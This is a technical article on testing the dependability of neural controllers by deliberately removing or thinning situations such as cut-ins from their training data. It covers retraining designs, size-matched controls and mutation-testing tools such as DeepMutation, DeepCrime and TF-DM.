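# Injecting missing and unrepresentative training situations into neural controllers to test their dependability

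## How gaps in training become faults in a controller

A neural controller is a neural network whose outputs steer a physical or simulated system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. It learns from recorded examples of good control, or from trial and error, rather than following a rule that developers wrote for each circumstance. Its behaviour therefore depends on which situations its training contained and how often they came up. A situation here is a class of operating conditions that calls for a recognisable response, such as another car cutting in. If a situation was absent from training, or present in the wrong proportion, the controller may respond badly to it in use, and reading the program code will not reveal why.

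Fault injection means deliberately introducing a defect under controlled conditions to observe its effect. Engineers were using it to test fault-tolerant computers by the early 1990s. Applied to training, it means deliberately leaving a situation out of the training data, or making it too common or too rare there, and then measuring how much worse the controller behaves.

### From fault to failure

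The vocabulary comes from work on dependable computing that goes back to a 1980 joint committee. In the best-known statement of that work, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a criterion for dependability, which is that a system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

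They also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that everyday speech uses interchangeably. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that leaves room for dispute about the actual cause. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and the input that activates a dormant fault is its activation pattern. Many errors never cause failures, because redundancy masks them or the system overwrites the wrong value before using it.

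Suppose a developer has 10,000 driving episodes for training a car-following controller, but first deletes the 500 cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead. The network's weights are then set without any examples of cut-ins, and this fault can lie dormant through hours of motorway driving. When a car does cut in, the network computes a braking command that is too weak, which is an error. When the command reaches the brakes, the controller has failed as a component, and according to Avižienis and colleagues, that failure is an external fault for the rest of the vehicle.

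Whether a missed detection makes the vehicle fail depends on the next few seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that harder braking afterwards can make up for a single missed detection, while a persistent miss may leave no room to recover. Distinguishing these cases requires a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it observes next, rather than a test that compares isolated outputs with the right answers.

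Avižienis and colleagues count omissions, where somebody fails to do something that needed doing, among human-made faults. A situation missing from training fits that description well. Such gaps are usually unintentional, but a team that skips an expensive round of data collection has introduced a deliberate, non-malicious fault. Avižienis and colleagues trace faults of this kind to economic trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong.

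### Fault injection as a controlled experiment

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a series of injections in terms of four sets, called FARM after their initials. F contains the faults to inject. A contains the activations, the workload that exercises the system and, with it, the fault. R contains the readouts that the experimenter records, and M contains the measures derived from them. For the cut-in example, F might contain several ways of deleting episodes, A a set of simulated drives, R the logged speeds and distances, and M how much the collision rate rises compared with a controller trained on all the episodes.

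The system that Arlat and colleagues tested was a distributed computer architecture with built-in fault tolerance, and their central measure was coverage, the proportion of injected faults that the system handles properly. If $n$ is the number of experiments and $N(T)$ the number in which the wanted response appears within an observation time $T$, the estimate is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{N(T)}{n}.$$

It errs on the pessimistic side, since a response that arrives after $T$ counts as none.

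Much of their advice also applies to controllers. When the aim is to measure how a system copes with errors, they class an experiment as non-significant if the injected fault never becomes active. A controller that never trained on cut-ins will show no fault on a test route without any, however many times it is driven. They also recommend statistically sampling both faults and activations from what the experimenter expects in operation, to reduce bias. And they stress that coverage is a probability conditional on a fault having occurred, so an estimate of overall dependability also needs the rate at which such faults occur. Engineers can often find failure rates for hardware components, but it is far harder to know how often development teams leave a given situation out of training, and an injection experiment cannot measure this.

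Applying the scheme to machine learning takes some care. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to test monitors, programs that watch a classifier and cancel its doubtful answers. The study put familiar images in A and replaced F with rules for generating unfamiliar ones, including images from new classes and images whose characteristics had shifted. Across 79 test datasets, the three monitors did no better than a random one. That design treats the unfamiliar input as the fault. When the fault is a training gap, the gap belongs in F and the cut-in that exposes it belongs in A.

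### Why the training data act as a specification

Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning. The developer collects pairs $(x_i, u_i)$, where $x_i$ is what the controller observes and $u_i$ is what a competent driver or an ideal controller did, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs come as close as possible to the recorded actions. The simplest variant, behavioural cloning, does only this. Sorting the training examples by situation shows where the frequencies enter. If $\ell_S(\theta)$ is the average discrepancy on examples of situation $S$, and $p_{\text{train}}(S)$ is the share of the examples that belong to $S$, training minimises

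$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_S p_{\text{train}}(S)\,\ell_S(\theta).$$

In operation, the same terms have different weights, $p_{\text{op}}(S)$. A situation with no training examples drops out of the training sum, so nothing in training penalises a bad response to it. The controller may still respond well by generalising from similar situations, but the training objective does not ensure this. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) describes this problem in a network that learned, by a procedure close to behavioural cloning, to compensate for faults and disturbances in a controlled system. A mismatch can arise as soon as the network encounters disturbances outside its training set. The paper's remedy is to keep adapting one layer of the network during operation.

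In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from its own experience rather than from recorded answers. It acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to increase the long-term total. How often a situation occurs in training therefore depends on how the developer set up the simulator and on the controller's own actions. For example, a controller that stays far behind the car ahead will experience different cut-ins from one that follows closely.

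Training data define what a neural controller should do, as written requirements do for ordinary software. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, contrast conventional systems, where developers encode the decision logic in source code, with neural networks, which derive it from large datasets. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) discuss what this means for certification in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a largely industrial group working on aircraft, trains and cars. Their example is the word "pedestrian", which a dictionary defines as "a person going on foot". That definition leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them but doesn't specify what a person looks like in an image. Examples eventually have to supply that meaning, so they conclude that the dataset "must be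 considered as a part of the system specification". On this view, a situation missing from the training data is a missing requirement, because the developer never specified what the controller should do in it.

### Two faults, defined

With $p_{\text{train}}(S)$ and $p_{\text{op}}(S)$ as the frequencies of a situation $S$ in training and in operation, $S$ is missing if

$$p_{\text{train}}(S) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{op}}(S) > 0.$$

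A situation $S$ is unrepresentative if it occurs in training but at a materially different frequency than in operation, or if the training examples of $S$ vary too little to cover what happens in operation.

In the invented example, suppose cut-ins make up 5% of episodes on the road and the same share of the full training set, or 500 of 10,000 episodes. Deleting all 500 brings $p_{\text{train}}$ to zero and makes the situation missing. Keeping 50 makes it unrepresentative, because cut-ins are then 50 of 9,550 episodes, or about 0.5%, a tenth of their frequency on the road. Keeping only the slow cut-ins also makes the situation unrepresentative, but it reduces both the share of cut-ins and their variety. To study variety alone, an experimenter would have to add slow cut-ins until there were 500 again.

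The definitions are hard to apply precisely. They depend on what counts as one situation. Deleting the fast cut-ins makes "fast cut-in" a missing situation but "cut-in" an unrepresentative one. "Materially" needs a threshold, which depends on the harm that a bad response would do. The frequencies also differ when a developer deliberately oversamples emergencies, which may well improve the controller. And $p_{\text{op}}$ is seldom known. Delseny and colleagues, who also define a representative sample by its proportions, concede that nobody can demonstrate representativeness when the population's distribution is unknown.

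Training data that leaves out a situation may still contain many of the inputs that situation produces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (2021), controllers trained only under nominal conditions kept some robustness in certain non-nominal ones. The researchers believe, but did not test, that this happened because training started from a very wide range of initial states, which had already given the network many of the inputs that non-nominal flight produces. Similarly, an experimenter who deletes every episode labelled "cut-in" may leave many in which the gap to the car in front suddenly shrinks because that car brakes hard.

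*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a repair to TaxiNet, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The researchers computed the regions of the runway from which the aircraft would fail, collected images from those regions in morning and night light, added them to the original training data and trained the network further. Both safety and performance improved. This reverses fault injection by filling gaps in the training data instead of creating them. The improvement suggests that the weakness lay in the data, although extra training of any kind might account for part of the gain.

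### Bit flips, wrong labels and poisoning

Much of the literature on fault injection in neural networks concerns hardware. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) is a typical example. It covers permanent and transient hardware faults in controllers for a simple grid world and for a drone, with 1,000 repetitions of each injection campaign. A flipped bit damages a network that may have been trained well, and if the flip is transient, reloading the stored weights repairs it. Reloading cannot repair a training gap, because the gap is in the stored weights. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical duplicate channels protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against reproducible development faults, which call for separately designed channels. A training gap is a fault of this second kind, so three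 copies of a controller that never learned about cut-ins will all brake too late.

Mislabelled data includes the situation but records the wrong response to it, for instance a cut-in episode where the log shows acceleration but the driver braked. Delseny and colleagues treat this as a problem of accuracy, separate from representativeness. The controller learns a bad response from mislabelled data, whereas a gap in the data leaves it with no taught response to the missing situation.

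An attacker who deletes cut-ins from a dataset produces the same network as an engineer who forgot to record them. But the attacker chooses the gap for the damage it will do, so tests that sample plausible accidental gaps give little assurance against malicious poisoning.

### Functional insufficiency and the disengagement figures

Car makers call much of this functional insufficiency. The older safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour, as after a memory error or a software deadlock. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from a functional insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that this is either an insufficiency of specification, such as a detection range too short for the roads in question, or a performance insufficiency, such as an object detector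 that misses too many obstacles. A triggering condition, such as bad weather or an object of unusual appearance, activates the insufficiency, much as an activation pattern activates a dormant fault.

A situation missing from the training data can be an insufficiency of specification, if the dataset counts as part of the specification, or a performance insufficiency, if one looks only at the poor responses that result. ISO 26262 might not cover it at all, because every component works as built. The same gap is therefore a fault in Avižienis and Laprie's terminology but not in the car industry's, and anyone reading statistics on the subject has to know which terminology applies.

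The most quoted statistics come from *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024). The study classified more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions when automated driving ended during road tests, from the reports that companies filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused disengagements five times as often as faults did. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping group, cites the 2023 conference version of the study and gives percentages that agree with this ratio: 14% for faults and 69% for functional insufficiencies.

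These numbers describe the test fleets of 2021. Fu and colleagues say the reports are often ambiguous, and they counted a fault only where the report clearly claimed one, which may have kept the 14% low. The 69% includes wrong maps and poor motion plans as well as missed pedestrians. Some of these have nothing to do with learning, so the figure is not an estimate of training gaps. The researchers also watched about ten hours of public road-test video and found 71 driving scenarios with visible insufficiencies, 62 of which they judged safety-critical. The cars showed no sign of an internal fault at the time. This is consistent with a training gap that the system's own checks do not detect, but video from outside the car cannot establish whether training was to blame.

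### Where to inject the fault

If a fault is whatever is judged to have caused an error, the fault behind a bad response to a cut-in can be located in the training data, in the resulting weights, or in what the running system does. Researchers have injected faults at each of these points. One view is that the experimenter should change the training data by a fixed rule, called a mutation operator, and retrain the network, because real gaps arise that way. Another is that altering the trained network directly, for instance by adding noise to its weights, is enough and avoids retraining. A third approach is to leave the network unchanged and corrupt what surrounds it. Hanselaar and colleagues did this by simulating missed objects and ghost objects in a car's picture of the road.

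## Removing situations from the data and training again

Most training gaps arise before training starts. For example, a team might record its 10,000 driving episodes on roads where cars rarely cut in, or a filter might mistakenly discard the episodes in which they do. In pre-training injection, the experimenter recreates such a gap by removing episodes from the data and running the ordinary training program on the rest.

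Testers remove situations and retrain mainly because nobody can predict how a missing situation will change a network's weights. It might affect a few of them or nearly all, and the network might cover the gap by generalising. Retraining produces the weights that a developer with the same incomplete data would have obtained, apart from random variation between training runs. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, add that the changes other tools make to an already trained network are unlikely to happen in practice. Retraining also lets testers express the dose as a number of episodes, which developers can act on. If collisions become frequent once training contains fewer than 200 cut-ins, a team knows to record at least that many. By contrast, nobody knows how many missing episodes a given amount of noise in the weights corresponds to.

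### The procedure, with cut-ins as the example

The experimenter first labels every episode according to whether it contains a cut-in, preferably using a rule based on recorded quantities, such as a car from the next lane entering the space ahead when that space is shorter than 40 metres. Before deleting anything, the experimenter sets test episodes aside, because the tests must still contain cut-ins. The experimenter then deletes the cut-in episodes from both the training data and the validation data, the examples that developers use to decide when to stop training, because a team that had never recorded a cut-in would have none in either set.

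The experimenter deletes all 500 cut-ins to create a missing situation, or 450 of them to create an unrepresentative one. The network's design, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data stay the same.

One retraining is not enough, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two networks trained on identical data will behave somewhat differently. Retraining with several seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, shows how much they vary. The tool DeepCrime, by Humbatova and her co-authors, by default trains the original and the altered version 20 times each and applies a statistical test to the results.

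The experimenter then compares the two groups of networks in simulated drives with and without cut-ins. The drives without cut-ins matter because a gap in the training data can damage other behaviour too, for instance if cut-ins had supplied most of the examples of hard braking.

If networks trained without cut-ins did worse on them, the cause would still be unclear. Removing the cut-ins also shrinks the training set by 500 episodes, and networks tend to do worse with less data. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer weight updates. The experimenter therefore trains a third group of networks after deleting 500 episodes at random. This size-matched control loses about 25 cut-ins on average, so cut-ins still make up about 5% of the remaining episodes. The collision rates in the table are invented.

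| Training set | Episodes | Cut-ins | Collisions in cut-in tests | Collisions in other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10,000 | 500 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Cut-ins deleted | 9,500 | 0 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Random control | 9,500 | about 475 | 2.4% | 1.1% |

If $r$ is the collision rate in the cut-in tests, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{gap}} - r_{\text{full}} = (r_{\text{gap}} - r_{\text{control}}) + (r_{\text{control}} - r_{\text{full}}).$$

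Of the 12.0-point increase, 11.6 points come from losing the situation and 0.4 from having less data. The control changes little because cut-ins are rare. If a situation made up 40% of the dataset, having less data could easily account for most of the increase.

The random deletion should remove whole episodes, not single frames. Neighbouring frames in a driving log are nearly identical, so deleting a random 5% of frames removes almost no information, and the control would understate the effect of having less data. The experimenter should also draw a new random selection for each retraining, so that the comparison does not depend on a single selection. On the tests without cut-ins, the control is at a slight disadvantage because it keeps only about 9,025 of the episodes without cut-ins, while the version trained without cut-ins keeps all 9,500.

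Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, used a design close to this one on chemistry data. Their models predicted how long short strands of nucleotides take to pass through a chromatography column, from two datasets of 876 and 870 records. In one series of experiments, they removed training records of every kind in steps of 10% until 10% remained. In another, they removed records from only one class, the compounds that had lost sulphur atoms, also in steps of 10%. Because 10% of one class is fewer records than 10% of the whole dataset, the two series did not remove the same number of records at each step. The models also used gradient boosting and support vector regression rather than neural networks.

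### DeepMutation's data operators

Many of the methods for such experiments come from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to assess their tests. They make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error. A test kills a mutant if it shows that the mutant behaves differently from the original program. A set of tests that kills few mutants will probably miss real errors too.

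*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. It defines eight mutation operators that are applied before training. Three change the training program and five change the training data. Each data operator has a global form, which applies to data of all types, and a local form, which applies to only one type.

| Data operator | What it does | Nearest equivalent in a controller's training |
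|---|---|---|
| Data repetition | Duplicates some examples | Local form: a situation that is too common |
| Label error | Gives examples wrong labels | A wrong response, not a gap |
| Data missing | Removes some examples | Local form: a missing or thinned situation |
| Data shuffle | Changes the order of the examples | None |
| Noise perturbation | Adds noise to the examples | Poor sensor data, not a gap |

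Local "data missing" is the closest of these to a missing-situation fault, and global "data missing" is what a size-matched control needs. Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the training data for each mutant and made ten global and ten local mutants per data operator. If the 1% figure is taken literally, both forms of "data missing" removed the same number of examples, which is the comparison described above, and the local form removed only part of the class it targeted. The digit dataset MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so removing 600 images of one digit leaves about nine-tenths of that digit's images.

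The usual mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Ma and colleagues found this too coarse, because a large test set contains at least one image that exposes almost any mutant. They count by class instead. Only test images that the original network classifies correctly take part. Such an image kills its class in a mutant if the mutant assigns the image to another class. With $n$ mutants and $K$ classes, and with $k_i$ as the number of classes that the images kill in mutant $i$, the score is

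$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i.$$

With two mutants and ten classes, tests that kill three classes in one mutant and five in the other score 8 out of 20, or 40%.

Ma and colleagues tested two networks trained on MNIST and one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For each network, they compared a balanced sample of images from all ten classes with a lopsided sample, in which each image had an 80% chance of coming from one particular class. They drew 5,000 images from the training data and 1,000 from the test data, and repeated the sampling five times. The balanced sample always had the higher mutation score, as they had expected. It also exposed more errors. On the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the mutants made before training misclassified an average of 17.20% of the balanced sample and 13.44% of the lopsided one. On the 1,000 MNIST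 test images, the averages were between 0.17% and 0.66%.

These numbers combine results from all eight operators, counting a removed layer the same as a removed group of images, so they don't isolate the effect of a missing situation. Some of the 17.20% is probably also ordinary variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues fixed the random seeds and trained on a single processor thread to make the runs repeatable, but removing even a few examples changes the order of the rest, which changes the course of training. Retraining the original network on intact data with new seeds would have shown how many of those errors appear without any fault.

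They also had a different purpose, which they state was to measure the quality of test data rather than to simulate human faults directly. They left open how closely the mutants resemble human mistakes. Their purpose explains why they discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the test images, since a mutant that almost any image can kill is useless for ranking tests. In a dependability study, such a mutant would be the most important result, because it would identify a gap in the training data that ruins the controller.

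### DeepCrime and the faults behind it

Humbatova and her co-authors started from faults that developers had reported. Their main source was an earlier classification of 92 fault types, drawn from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and interviews with practitioners. Two of them divided the 149 forum and GitHub reports between them and proposed an operator to imitate each fault, except those that crash the program, because a crash is too easy to notice to reveal anything about the tests. The same two initially agreed on 42 of the 49 fault types from the interviews and settled the other seven in a meeting.

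This classification yielded 27 operators, and two further studies of real faults added five and three, for a total of 35. DeepCrime implements 24 of them. Most of the other 11 alter a network's layers in ways that force further changes elsewhere and can crash the program. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the tool is based on 793 real faults.

Five of the 24 operators change the training data. Three of them alter labels, add noise, or make two classes overlap by copying examples of one under the other's label. The two that concern gaps are these:

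- "Remove portion of training data" deletes a chosen percentage, taking the same proportion from every class. It imitates a team that has too little data.
- "Unbalance training data" calculates the average number of examples per class, finds the classes that fall below it, and deletes a chosen percentage of their examples. It imitates data that is already lopsided and makes it more so.

Applied to driving, the first of these serves as a control for dataset size, and it is better suited to this than purely random deletion because it preserves the proportions exactly. The second can make situations unrepresentative or remove them entirely. Suppose the 10,000 episodes include 5,500 of ordinary following, 3,000 of stop-and-go traffic, 1,000 merges and 500 cut-ins. The average is 2,500 per class, so a setting of 50% deletes 500 merges and 250 cut-ins, which leaves both situations unrepresentative.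 A setting of 100%, the highest that Humbatova and her co-authors used, deletes both classes. The user can also choose which class to reduce, for example to test cut-ins alone. To compare the two methods fairly, the user must convert the percentages, since half of the cut-ins is only 2.5% of the dataset.

Controllers usually output continuous quantities such as a steering angle. For these, DeepCrime by default sorts the examples by output into three groups: values at least one standard deviation below zero, values at least one standard deviation above zero, and everything between. If the output is acceleration, the groups are roughly strong braking, gentle driving and strong acceleration. Unbalancing them would delete examples of hard braking of every kind, including for red lights, but keep every cut-in that needed only light braking. An experimenter who wants to remove a situation therefore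 has to label the examples by situation instead of using the default groups.

Standard test sets can miss the damage done by removing training data. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, used DeepCrime on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a network that estimates where a person is looking. The original test sets failed to detect mutants from several operators, including the two that delete data. The researchers then searched for new inputs that the original networks handled correctly and the mutants did not. Adding these inputs to the test sets raised the number of detected mutants by an average of 63%. When the researchers left one mutant out of the search, the enlarged test set still detected it 82% of the time.

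Testing each situation separately reveals serious gaps that an overall collision rate can hide. In the cut-in example, if cut-ins are 5% of the test drives and their collision rate rises from 2% to 14%, the overall rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which may well be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

DeepCrime is still used, but less to mutate training data than to mutate training programs. *TensorMutation* (2026) generates its mutants with DeepCrime but leaves out the data operators because nearly all published collections of real faults concern the training program. Only one of 16 studies with such collections covers anything else. Few documented real gaps in training data are therefore available for comparison with injected ones.

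### TF-DM and the experiments with ensembles

Narayanan and Pattabiraman (2021), at the University of British Columbia, studied the networks rather than the tests. In *TF-DM*, they presented an injector for studying how well models withstand faulty data and tried it on six models and three datasets. Its repository, DependableSystemsLab's *TensorFlow Data Mutator (TF-DM)*, offers data removal, repetition, shuffling, noise and label errors, each in an adjustable amount.

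Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, used the injector for a much larger study. They trained seven networks of different designs on the same faulty data and compared each network alone with an ensemble, in which the networks vote on each answer. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German collection of traffic signs with 39,209 training images in 43 classes. The researchers removed or mislabelled 10% to 80% of the training images, or repeated 10% to 50%. They evaluated 308 configurations, each 20 times.

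Accuracy alone would have mixed up a network's general ability with its tolerance of faults. Chan and colleagues therefore defined the accuracy delta. Let $M_g$ be a network trained on intact data, $M_f$ the same design trained on faulty data, and $y$ the right answer for test image $x$. Then

$$AD = \frac{|\{x : M_f(x) \neq y \text{ and } M_g(x) = y\}|}{|\{x : M_g(x) = y\}|}.$$

It is the share of images classified correctly without the fault that are misclassified with it. The table lists plain accuracies before and after removing 30% of the training images.

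| Dataset | Ensemble, intact data | Ensemble, 30% removed | Best single network, intact data | Best single network, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.79% | 98.68% | 99.00% | 97.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.28% | 82.02% | 92.77% | 79.35% |
| Traffic signs | 92.40% | 88.26% | 94.74% | 86.43% |

In every comparison, the best single network outperformed the ensemble on intact data but did worse than it after situations were removed from the training data. The most accurate networks were not necessarily the most resilient, and deeper networks often degraded more than shallow ones. Going from three networks to five improved the ensemble more than going from five to seven.

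TF-DM removes images at random from the whole dataset, so its removal series is comparable to the control in the cut-in experiment, but it has no treatment in which a particular situation is removed. The series is useful because it shows how much damage losing data can do on its own. The best single network lost more than eight points on traffic signs. An experimenter who deleted a situation that made up 30% of a dataset and saw a fall of this size could not attribute it to the absence of that situation.

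In the same study, randomly removing 30% of CIFAR-10 increased the ensemble's errors most on cats, which it tended to mistake for dogs or frogs. Errors on dogs did not increase much, although the ensemble had often misclassified them before the removal. Random deletion therefore affects some classes more than others even when it removes about the same share of each. A control trained on randomly reduced data needs the same situation-specific tests as the network with the gap, because its average over all situations would be a poor substitute.

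The ensemble's accuracy delta understates the damage because it counts only the images that all seven networks classified correctly after training on intact data. On traffic signs, the weakest network reached 71.50% accuracy, so the measure excludes more than a quarter of the test images, and those are the harder ones. Removing 30% of the training data lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about four points, but its accuracy delta was only 0.19%. Most of the harm evidently fell on the excluded images. Images of rare situations would tend to be excluded too, so this measure is a poor choice for studying training gaps.

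Chan and colleagues suggest that a difference between training and operating conditions can be modelled as a fault in the training data, and that ensembles can mitigate it. Random removal does not test whether ensembles help against a missing situation, because every network still sees examples of every class. If the cut-ins are removed, all seven networks lack them, so even networks of different designs may fail together. The better argument for ensembles is that networks of different designs may make different mistakes, and their disagreement can serve as a warning. In one example, with half of the labels false, four of the seven networks misread a speed-limit sign, but each gave a different wrong answer. Deleting one class completely and counting how often the networks disagree would show whether they also disagree when a situation is missing.

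The group continued this work in *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues), which compared five techniques for coping with faulty training data. Ensembles were the most resilient but required a lot of computation. To reduce this computation, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) used D-semble, a search method that favours diverse combinations of networks and so needs less training to find a good one. Chan's thesis, *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, brings the work together and covers four classification datasets.

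A controller's mistake changes the inputs it receives next, unlike a classifier's mistake on an image. An eight-point drop in accuracy on traffic signs therefore doesn't predict how many more collisions a car would have. Deleting situations and retraining works the same way for controllers, but the effect has to be measured in closed-loop tests. Voting also has to be adapted, because seven steering angles rarely match, and one option would be to take their median.

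### What retraining costs

The most common complaint about this method is how long training takes. The ensemble study needed 15.5 days of training on two machines with modest graphics processors, even with small images. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single configuration could take up to two weeks on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

For the cut-in experiment, five doses with a control for each, plus the full dataset, make 11 training sets. Retraining 20 times on each takes 220 runs, or 55 days on a single machine if one run takes six hours. Retraining five times instead would take about two weeks but double the standard error of each average, which is acceptable for an effect of 12 points but not for one of half a point. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) uses five retrainings and also investigates whether choosing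 operator settings carefully can reduce the number of mutants needed.

One random deletion of 500 episodes can serve as the control for every situation that has about 500 examples, so ten such situations need 12 training sets instead of 21.

The controller needs to be retrained from scratch on the data without cut-ins. Cut-ins have already shaped the finished controller's weights, and further training without them may remove that influence only slowly or not at all. Starting from a network that someone else trained on other data carries a similar risk unless the experimenter knows that this data contained no cut-ins. Chan and colleagues avoided pre-trained weights because they had not examined how faulty data affects a network that starts from them.

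Repeated retraining is practical for a small steering or flight controller. But if a large driving model takes weeks to train, an experimenter will be able to test a few gaps at most, and which gaps they choose then matters more than how many random seeds they use.

### Near-duplicates and overlapping situations

Deleting every episode labelled "cut-in" does not guarantee that the network never trains on one, because the labelling rule may miss a motorcycle that slips in from the side or a car that drifts across over five seconds. If 40 such episodes remain, cut-ins are rare in the training data rather than missing, and the experiment will underestimate the effect of removing them completely. The experimenter can check for this by searching the remaining training data for the episodes most similar to each test-set cut-in in distance, closing speed and sideways movement.

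Other episodes that resemble cut-ins, such as those in which the gap shrinks because the car ahead brakes hard, belong in the data. A real team that forgot to record cut-ins would still have these episodes, so deleting them would make the injected fault less realistic. However, keeping them makes it harder to interpret a result in which removing cut-ins has only a small effect. The network may have generalised from quite different situations, or it may have been trained on nearly the same inputs in episodes not classed as cut-ins.

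Widening the deletion in stages can distinguish these cases. The experimenter might delete the 500 cut-ins, then also 200 merges at short distance, then also 800 episodes in which the gap closed quickly for any other reason, each time with a control of the same size. If collisions in the cut-in tests rise sharply only at the last stage, those 800 episodes had been making up for the missing cut-ins. If collisions never rise sharply, the controller learned to handle cut-ins from a broader range of situations.

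Overlap between situations can also make the effect look too large. Cut-ins happen mostly in dense traffic, so deleting them may also remove half of the dense-traffic driving, a loss that a random control will not reproduce. A closer control deletes 500 episodes without cut-ins but with the same mix of traffic, speed and weather, provided the dataset has enough of them. If nearly every dense-traffic episode contains a cut-in, the experiment can measure only the combined effect of losing both.

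## Controllers that gather their own experience

An experimenter can delete cut-ins from recorded driving because the recording stays the same throughout training. Reinforcement learning usually has no such recording, because the controller, called an agent, gathers its experience as it trains. To remove cut-ins, the experimenter has to change the process that produces them, and some may still occur.

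### Why a removed situation can return

Training consists of many episodes, here drives that last until a collision or a time limit. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, and training keeps changing it. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ of $K$, $\rho$ the distribution of initial states and $E$ the simulator with its settings, the expected share of episodes that contain situation $S$ is

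$$p_{\text{train}}(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(S \text{ occurs} \mid \rho, E, \pi_k).$$

The experimenter can set $\rho$ and $E$, but the policies emerge from training. The dose is therefore partly an outcome of the experiment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simulator stages a cut-in in 5% of 100,000 drives. The other simulated cars also change lanes when they find a gap of more than 30 metres, which produces an unstaged cut-in in 1% of drives. Switching off the staged cut-ins leaves about 1,000 others, so cut-ins become rare rather than missing. The 1% will also change as the agent learns. An untrained agent that brakes at random opens long gaps, while a later policy that follows closely opens few. Exploration, in which the agent tries actions it doesn't currently rate as best, can open them again. The experimenter therefore has to count the cut-ins during training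 and report that count as the dose.

Deleting recorded episodes shrinks the dataset, but a simulator replaces each missing cut-in with another drive, so the amount of training stays the same and the experiment doesn't need a control for dataset size. However, because the agent gathers its own experience, the gap can change the rest of that experience too. An agent that never meets a cut-in may learn to follow more closely, and will then have less practice at longer distances. A development team with the same gap would get the same side effect, so the measured effect of the gap should include it, but it makes the cause of a later collision harder to establish.

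*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains comparison agents with offline reinforcement learning, which does use a fixed dataset. The agent learns only from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An experimenter can delete cut-ins from these records as from any other dataset, although the policy that generated the records has already influenced which situations they contain.

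### Four places to create the gap

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) presents RLMutation, a framework that provides mutation operators for reinforcement learning. Lu, Sun and Sun published an earlier set in 2022. The table compares both sets with the places where an experimenter could create a gap.

| Place | Change in the cut-in example | What can still happen | Published operators |
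|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Start no drive with a car about to cut in | A cut-in develops later in the drive | None in either set |
| Environment parameters | Stop other cars from changing lanes | No cut-ins | None in either set for training |
| Stored experience | Discard the steps recorded during cut-ins | Cut-ins occur, but the agent does not learn from them | Lu, Sun and Sun: lose, repeat or modify experiences |
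| Exploration | Reduce the share of random actions | Cut-ins occur, but less variedly | Lu, Sun and Sun: alter the exploration rate |

Most simulators need only a small change to restrict the initial states or the environment's parameters during training. Testers already vary both after training. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2026 study, describes the typical test input as an environment configuration or an initial state. An experimenter could withhold a range of configurations or initial states from training and then test the agent on that range.

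Results from He and colleagues give some reason to expect that initial states matter. They varied how episodes began for an agent controlling Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, and their search found an average of 252 failures. After they fine-tuned the agent on data from the testing phase, it failed in about 2% of the known cases, though a new search found 105 failures. The original agent may have lacked experience of those starts, but the additional training could also have helped in other ways.

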